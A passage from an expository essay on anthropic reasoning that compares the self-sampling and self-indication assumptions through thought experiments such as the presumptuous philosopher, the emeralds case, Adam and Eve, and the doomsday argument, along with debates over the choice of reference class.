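Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment about physics. Scientists have narrowed the possible theories of everything down to two. The first says the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second says it contains a trillion trillion trillion. The theories are otherwise equally plausible, and a simple experiment will rule one of them out. A philosopher says the experiment is unnecessary, since SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely than the first. Bostrom and Ćirković regard this case as close to a refutation of SIA, and *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* describes it as the most effective defence of Carter's methods.

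Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories start out equally probable. He doubts that they would, and suggests that perhaps a theory should lose credibility in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. Bostrom and Ćirković reply that cosmologists show no such preference for small universes. They also construct a version in which the theories agree about size and disagree only about how densely observers populate space. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against one thousand on the crowded theory, and loses when an experiment favors its rival. He is happy to make the same bet again, because the experiment's one-in-a-million chance of misleading everyone is still far greater than the one-in-a-trillion chance he gives the rival theory.

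The philosopher does look foolish, but so would almost anybody if the story stipulated a result that they had given only about one chance in a million. The deeper worry is that he ignores good evidence. Adelstein responds that nobody should be completely certain of SIA. Even a modest doubt about the principle would allow an experiment to change the philosopher's mind.

Adelstein argues that SSA also has presumptuous consequences. If archaeologists found strong evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans just like us, an SSA reasoner would have to resist it, because we would be improbably late if so many people had lived before us. The comparison is fair as long as those humans belong in the reference class, and it suggests that both principles let people draw conclusions about the world that would normally require fieldwork.

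Leslie's objection to SIA, which Olum discusses, has the same structure as the coin variant. The astronomer L. S. Marochnik proposed that planets form only around stars at a particular distance from the centre of the galaxy. Suppose he had proposed this before anyone knew where the Sun was, and observers then found it near that distance. Leslie thinks this would strongly support the theory. Under SIA, however, a rival theory with planets everywhere starts out much more probable because it implies more observers, and the discovery only makes the two theories equally probable. Olum accepts this result but admits that it is counterintuitive.

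Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, calls SIA an ad hoc hypothesis with little to recommend it beyond cancelling the doomsday argument. He objects that it favours theories with absurd numbers of observers, such as 10^99 in each planetary system. This example is unconvincing, since SIA applies only when other things are equal, and physics already makes such numbers practically impossible. He also objects that if a credible theory implies infinitely many observers, SIA makes it infinitely more likely than any finite rival, before we consider any astronomical evidence. This objection is harder to answer, and some defenders accept the conclusion. The blog post *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption* treats one's existence as infinitely strong evidence for infinitely many people, though its author allows for the chance of being mistaken about the theory.

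SIA may also conflict with observation. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) points out that SIA leads us to expect a universe crowded with civilisations, but searches have found no sign of any. The paper suggests that to reconcile the two, a believer in SIA needs something that suppresses observers, such as a destructive process that spreads from one region to another like an infection. Astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the sky, so the lack of detections so far is limited evidence against SIA.

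### Conditioning on everything you remember

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), the statistician Radford Neal rejects both principles. He proposes that you use all your evidence, down to your taste in music and the name of your kindergarten teacher, but leave out the fact that this evidence is yours. You ask only how probable it is that someone with exactly your memories exists.

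Suppose each recipient in the coin variant has some tiny probability ε of having your memories. Before you learn the century, the probability that such a person exists is about 3ε on tails and 5003ε on heads, so your credence in tails is 3/5006. Once your memories include learning that you are early, only the three early recipients could match them. The probability is then about 3ε on either outcome, so your credence in tails is 1/2. SIA gives the same answers, but Neal's method doesn't need a reference class or a special rule about existence. In Emeralds, his method also gives a probability of 5000/5003 that the person with your memories lives in the later century. The approximation works as long as the universe is small enough that a second person with the same memories is unlikely to exist.

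Neal tests such methods by imagining companions who share all of an observer's information. Each early recipient could have a friend who has no emerald and who lives whichever way the coin lands. If the recipient treats herself as a random sample from all recipients, she is 99.94% sure of tails. Her friend, treating herself as a random sample from the three friends, gives tails a probability of 1/2. They still disagree after any amount of discussion, even though they have the same information. They can agree under SSA by putting recipients and friends in one reference class, but then both become 99.88% sure of tails. Under SIA or Neal's method, both give tails a probability of 1/2.

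Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), think that Neal left out a step. Their method, Full Indexical Conditioning, multiplies the probability that someone with your memories exists by the probability of selecting that person from the whole population. In the coin variant, with recipients as the population, this gives 3ε × 1/3 on tails and 3ε × 1/5003 on heads, so the probability of tails is again 5003/5006, as under SSA.

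They object that Neal's method is itself presumptuous. They imagine a prisoner called Alice who knows almost nothing about the universe. Her prior for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet is spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. Using Neal's method, she becomes 99.9% confident, merely because she exists, that this chance is above one in a thousand. With the extra step, she learns only that the universe was reasonably likely to produce at least one observer. Neal would dispute that this makes the extra step right. He argues that when theories differ in how densely observers populate a universe of fixed size, the denser theory does gain support. He considers the matter unclear only when the theories describe universes of different sizes.

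Brewer and colleagues also say that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question. The coin variant looks like a counterexample. The class of all recipients is large enough to include everyone whose existence is in doubt, and with it an early recipient should be 99.94% sure of tails. Her credence in tails falls to about 1/2 if the class also includes 60 billion people whose existence does not depend on the coin.

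## Whether the doomsday argument follows

In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom illustrates the argument by supposing that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever have lived. Based on ordinary evidence about war, disease and asteroids, you give the smaller total a prior probability of 5% and the larger one 95%. You then take account of your birth rank, about 60 billion.

Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, you were equally likely to have any rank from the first to the last. The probability of your exact rank is therefore 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large. By Bayes's rule, your credence in the smaller total should be

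(0.05 × 1/200 billion) / (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion) = 1000/1019, or about 98%.

Learning your birth rank multiplies the odds on the smaller total number of humans by a thousand. As with the names in the hat, someone who gave the smaller total a low enough prior probability would still expect the larger one.

Even the smaller total leaves 140 billion people to be born. If the world's population settled at 12 billion and people lived for 80 years on average, there would be about 150 million births a year, so 140 billion births would take more than 900 years. A much smaller population could last far longer. Bostrom adds that our descendants might change so much that they no longer belong in the reference class. The argument would then predict only that this change will happen before vastly more humans have lived. If there will be infinitely many humans, it is unclear what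 the argument implies.

Critics of the doomsday argument accept its arithmetic but dispute the two likelihoods, which treat you as if you could have had any birth rank.

### Knowing your birth rank

A recipient in Emeralds does not know which century she is in, whereas we have always known roughly when we live. Bostrom does not think this difference alone defeats the doomsday argument. He imagines a Mr. Simpson who tosses a coin to choose between an urn of ten numbered balls and an urn of a million. Simpson draws ball 7 and announces that the two urns are still equally likely. You could correct him by asking how likely he would have thought a 7 was from each urn before he looked. The question makes sense even if he saw the number the instant he drew the ball.

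A defender of the doomsday argument could try the same method on a sceptic by describing a hypothetical situation that meets three conditions. First, the sceptic does not know his birth rank in that situation. Second, he now thinks it would be rational for him to assign the probabilities the argument uses there. Third, learning his birth rank there would leave him with the same relevant information he has now.

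Bostrom considers a case involving extraterrestrials, in which scientists find that humans are either the only intelligent species or one of a million similar species. At first the evidence points to a million. Simpson then has no idea of his rank among all observers, so he applies SSA. Later evidence shows that humans are alone. Simpson now knows that his rank is about 60 billion, and it seems that he must accept the doomsday calculation.

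The example fails because Simpson knew all along that he was roughly the 60 billionth human, but not where his species came in the order. If each species had 200 billion members and they lived one after another, he could think that his overall rank could be about 60 billion, 260 billion, 460 billion and so on, and give no credence to the ranks in between. Learning that there were no other species would then give him no reason to favour a short human history.

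Bostrom's early paper *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* describes a more promising situation, which Leslie had also discussed. You are in an isolation chamber with amnesia and do not know your birth rank. But you would still need all the evidence behind your estimate of the risk of extinction, and much of it would reveal the date. If you remembered the history of nuclear weapons up to a certain year and nothing later, you could guess when you lived. The recipients of the emeralds avoid this problem because the plan they know covers both centuries.

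Even a perfect amnesia chamber would not settle whether the doomsday argument follows, because someone who accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA) would enter it already favouring the larger total, and learning her rank would only return her to her original estimate. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom leaves the search for a suitable situation unfinished, which sceptics may take as a reason to keep doubting the argument.

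Pereira (2020), in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that Leslie's bet works equally well for doomsday. Suppose everyone who ever lives has to bet on whether they are among the first 3/5003 of all humans or the last 5000/5003. The most people win if everyone bets on the last 5000/5003, and Pereira regards this case as equivalent to Emeralds.

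Betting that one is in the late group works as a policy for everyone, whatever the total number of humans turns out to be. But suppose someone knows that she is about the 60 billionth human. If there will be 200 trillion humans, the early group, the first 3/5003 of them, is the first 120 billion, which includes her. If there will be 200 billion, the early group is only the first 120 million, so she is in the late group. For her, betting that she is in the late group is therefore the same as betting on the smaller total. Everyone else alive today is in the same position, so they will all win or all lose together. She can agree that 99.94% of humans would win by following the policy and still not know whether her generation would be among the losers.

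A different policy might suit people who know their ranks and think the larger total more likely. Under this policy, the first 120 billion people bet that they are early, and everybody after them bets that they are late. If there will be 200 trillion humans, this policy produces about 120 billion more winners than Pereira's. If there will be 200 billion, it produces nearly 120 billion fewer. Someone who is 95% confident of the larger total should therefore expect more winners from this policy than from Pereira's.

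Pereira's policy does better if the aim is to maximize the expected proportion of humans who win. The 120 billion people whose bets differ are 60% of the smaller population but only 0.06% of the larger one, and this thousandfold difference is exactly the doomsday shift. In Emeralds the number of people is fixed, so the policy with the most winners also has the highest proportion of winners. Leslie's betting argument therefore gives no reason to prefer maximizing the proportion of winners over the number, or the reverse, so it does not extend to doomsday in the way Pereira suggests.

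### A future that is not yet settled

Leslie also accepted that the doomsday argument is considerably weaker if the world is indeterministic and nothing has yet settled how many people will ever live, as Franceschi (2009) notes in *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*. In *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument*, Leslie (2008) again allowed that the argument might not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in such a world. This problem does not arise in the emeralds case because the experimenters' firm plan settles the numbers in advance.

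This concession is limited, since Bostrom reports Leslie's view that the reasoning still works without difficulty if the relevant parts of the future are "as good as determined". That would include an asteroid already on course to hit the Earth, even if nobody has noticed it, but might not include a war that depends on decisions nobody has made yet. Optimists who think present conditions almost guarantee a long future also cannot rely much on indeterminism to resist the argument. They are treating the future as nearly determined, which is when Leslie thinks the argument applies.

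William Eckhardt, an early critic of the doomsday argument, objected that no random selection could give "appropriate weight to unborn members of the population". Franceschi turns this objection into an urn experiment. Someone tosses a fair coin and puts ten numbered balls in an urn whichever way it lands. If it lands heads, she will add another 990 balls later. You draw a ball before she adds any, and it is number 5. The chance of drawing it was 1/10 whether the coin landed heads or tails, so your credence in heads should stay at 1/2. If heads had instead meant that all 1,000 balls were in the urn from the start, the chance of drawing number 5 on heads would have been only 1/1000, and you should be about 99% confident of tails.

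Franceschi finds no objective reason to prefer either urn as a model of our situation and provisionally gives each a probability of 1/2. If you thought both kinds of urn equally likely and then drew ball 5, your credence in the smaller number of balls would still rise from 50% to about 66%.

In Franceschi's urn, the coin has already landed when you draw, so the final number of balls is settled. The shift disappears because you know that you are drawing before anyone adds the extra balls. The urn therefore illustrates the effect of knowing the date more than the effect of indeterminism. It would be a bad model of Emeralds, where the recipient does not know the date. Applying it to our own situation assumes that we should reason only from the present date and never from ignorance of it, which defenders of the doomsday argument deny.

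The coin variant is a better test of indeterminism. Suppose the experimenters give out the three early emeralds first and toss the coin a year later. You have an emerald and have just learned that you are in the earlier century, so you know that the toss is still to come. SSA's calculation doesn't depend on when the coin is tossed, so your credence in tails should again be about 99.94%, even though the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet.

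Applying SSA to a future coin toss gives a result much harder to believe than the original one. Philosophers generally accept some form of David Lewis's Principal Principle, which says that your credence in an outcome should match its known chance unless you have special information about it. Bostrom defends SSA by arguing that knowing your place in the order of births counts as special information. Leslie can instead treat the future toss as unsettled and resist the shift away from 50%. But then moving the toss from the day before the emeralds are given out to the day after could change a recipient's credence from 99.94% to 50%, although she learns nothing new about the coin. If 50% is right for the later toss, it is hard to see why it would be wrong for the earlier one. SIA gives 50% in both cases.

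Bostrom examined the same problem in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001) and again in *Anthropic Bias*. In one case, Adam and Eve are the only people in the world. They know that if Eve has a child they will have billions of descendants, and that otherwise there will never be anyone else. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy, because they were certain to be among the first two humans if Eve does not conceive, but had less than a one in a billion chance of being so early if she does. Even if the ordinary risk of conception is about 1/2, the self-sampling assumption, with all humans in the reference class, implies that the risk is negligible.

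Bostrom points out that this would not give Eve any power over her own body. An observer who knew the biological facts but was not one of the first two humans would still put the risk at 1/2. Eve would be reasoning correctly under SSA but would probably be misled, as a few people in unusual positions always are when they rely on probabilities. He still finds the advice deeply counterintuitive.

Leslie does not accept that Eve should ignore the risk, because he thinks her world is indeterministic. Bostrom replies that determinism is irrelevant, and that in any case we can ask what SSA would imply if Eve knew her world was deterministic. This is a good reply, because the serpent's advice seems equally bad whether or not the laws of nature have already fixed the outcome. If indeterminism doesn't explain why the advice is bad, the mistake may be counting Eve's billions of possible descendants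 in her reference class.

### Leslie's choice of reference class

Leslie thought people could choose the reference class more or less as they liked. You can include descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence if you want to know how long humans will survive in any form, or leave such descendants out if you are interested only in people like us. Bostrom compares this to asking how many red balls an urn holds. "Red" is vague, but you can get a sensible answer whether you count everything from faint pink to dark purple or only the pinks and medium reds.

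The argument seems to run into trouble if the reference class is very narrow. If the class contained only people born in the same week as you or later, you would have been remarkably early in it unless humanity ended soon after your birth. Leslie answers that you must adjust the prior to fit the class. The prior probability that humanity would end in the week you were born was tiny, so even a large proportional increase should not have alarmed you.

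Bostrom shows that this does not work when two reference classes apply to the same question. Suppose you are sure that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when the human race does, and you give a 25% probability to this happening before 2100. Your reference class could be all humans, or only the people who know about Crick and Watson.

Suppose that surviving past 2100 would make the total number of humans who ever live ten times larger, but the number who ever know about Crick and Watson a hundred times larger. Your credence in extinction before 2100 then rises from 25% to about 77% if the reference class is all humans, and to about 97% if it is those who know about Crick and Watson. Adjusting the prior cannot reconcile these figures, because both start from the same one. Leslie's freedom to choose the reference class is harmless when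 different classes go with different questions, but here it gives one person two incompatible answers to the same question.

### Observer-moments and narrower classes

Bostrom's final theory replaces whole observers with observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's experience. On this theory, you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. For example, if a man with severe amnesia spends two hours in one room and one hour in another, his credence that he is in the first room should be 2/3 throughout.

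The change matters because a recipient can use one class while she is wondering which century she is in and another once she has found out. To apply the theory, you divide the prior probability of each possible history equally among the observer-moments in that history that belong to your class. You then add up the shares of the observer-moments that fit your evidence and compare the totals across histories.

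In Emeralds there is only one history. Suppose each recipient spends an hour wondering which century they are in. All 5,003 have the same information during that hour, so they belong in the same reference class, and each recipient's hour gets 1/5003 of the credence. The credence in the later century is still 5000/5003. It would change only if the two groups spent different lengths of time in ignorance. If the early recipients spent two hours wondering and the later ones spent one, it would be 5000/5006.

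In the coin variant, an early recipient who has learned her century still has a credence of 5003/5006 in tails if her reference class includes later recipients who have learned theirs. But she can use a class that contains only people who know they are early. This class has three members however the coin lands, so they share the full prior of 1/2 for each outcome, and her credence in tails is 1/2.

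The same choice of reference class blocks the doomsday argument. If your class contains only people who know that they were born at about our point in history, it is the same size whether the final total is 200 billion or 200 trillion. Your birth rank then doesn't change your credence in the smaller total, which stays at 5%. Likewise, Eve can leave her possible descendants out of her class and take the ordinary risk of pregnancy seriously.

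This reverses Bostrom's conclusion from Incubator, that learning you are in the group that exists either way must raise your credence in tails. He now says the argument left out a change in information. When a recipient learns the century, she gains a fact, but she also stops being an observer-moment that doesn't know the century. Her new evidence is not just her old evidence plus a new fact, so Bayes's rule does not require her to use the credence she had planned.

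The reply creates a problem for anyone who begins without knowing her century. Before learning it, a recipient thinks that tails is 99.94% likely if she is early. She should therefore be willing to pay about 0.9994 for a ticket that pays 1 on tails, with her money back if she turns out to be late. If she then learns that she is early and her credence in tails is 1/2, she should be willing to sell the ticket for 0.50. This is a poor way to plan, because she loses about half a unit if she is early and only breaks even if she is late. People who have always known roughly when they live don't face this problem, because they never had the earlier credence to bet on.

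Bostrom limits how narrow the reference class can be. Suppose three people are in separate rooms, and each can see their own beard. Under one theory, two of the beards are black and one is white, while under another, one is black and two are white. The theories are equally probable at first, and you are one of the three and see that your beard is black. This should raise your credence in the first theory to 2/3, but it would stay at 1/2 if your reference class contained only people with black beards. In a universe large enough for almost every possible observation to occur somewhere, such a narrow class would prevent scientists from learning much from their measurements.

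Leslie's Two Batches also limits how narrow the reference class can be, because the woman's inference works only if her class includes men. Anyone who accepts her inference has included people who know they are of a different sex, so they need a reason to exclude people who know they live at a different date.

Bostrom's tentative reason is that the men and women in Two Batches face the same uncertainty about the plan and can apply the same rule to it, whereas a later recipient in the coin variant who knows her century can deduce that the coin landed heads. A human with a birth rank of 100 trillion would likewise know that the total number of humans was not 200 billion. But Bostrom admits that it is hard to say when two people are following the same rule, and he suspects that the choice of reference class will always be partly subjective.

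Pereira considers the defence ad hoc and warns that it could put every distinct conscious thought in a class of its own, which would make this kind of reasoning useless. Bostrom's case of the bearded men rules out that extreme but does not show how broad the reference class should be. The doomsday argument needs a very broad one, which includes people in the distant future who may have different beliefs and concerns, and perhaps minds that run on different physical structures. Bostrom concludes that nobody is rationally obliged to use such a class. In contrast, someone who bets on the later century in Emeralds has to include only people who, like her, do not know which century they are in.
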